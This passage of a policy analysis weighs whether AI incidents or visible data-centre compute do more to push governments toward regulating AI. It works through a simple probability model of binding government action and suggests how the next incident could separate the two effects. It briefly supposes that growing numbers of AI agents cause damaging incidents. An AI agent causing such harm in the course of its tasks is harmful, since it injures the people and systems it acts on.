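Incidents therefore seem to move national governments more than compute does, at least towards talks about AI's dangers. Visible compute has moved local and state governments more, mostly towards limits on construction. The evidence for both comes from a few cases in one year, and neither incidents nor compute had led to a binding cap on training by December 2026. Trump continued to oppose a slowdown even after the summer's incidents and calls for one from leaders of AI companies.

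Compute can also make incidents more common, because the number of AI agents the world can run is growing quickly and more agents have more chances to do damage. Suppose binding government action has a 5% chance in a quiet year and a 35% chance in a year with a serious incident. If half of all years have a serious incident, the average chance is 20% per year. If more agents raise that share to 80%, the average rises to 29%. Safer models could cancel the effect, and governments might grow used to incidents that cause little lasting harm.

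The next serious incident could help to separate the effect of incidents from the effect of large data centres. If legislators respond by requiring tests for AI models, including in states with hardly any data centres, the incident itself will probably have prompted them to act. If they mostly add support for moratoriums already under discussion, the incident will have strengthened a movement that large data centres had started.
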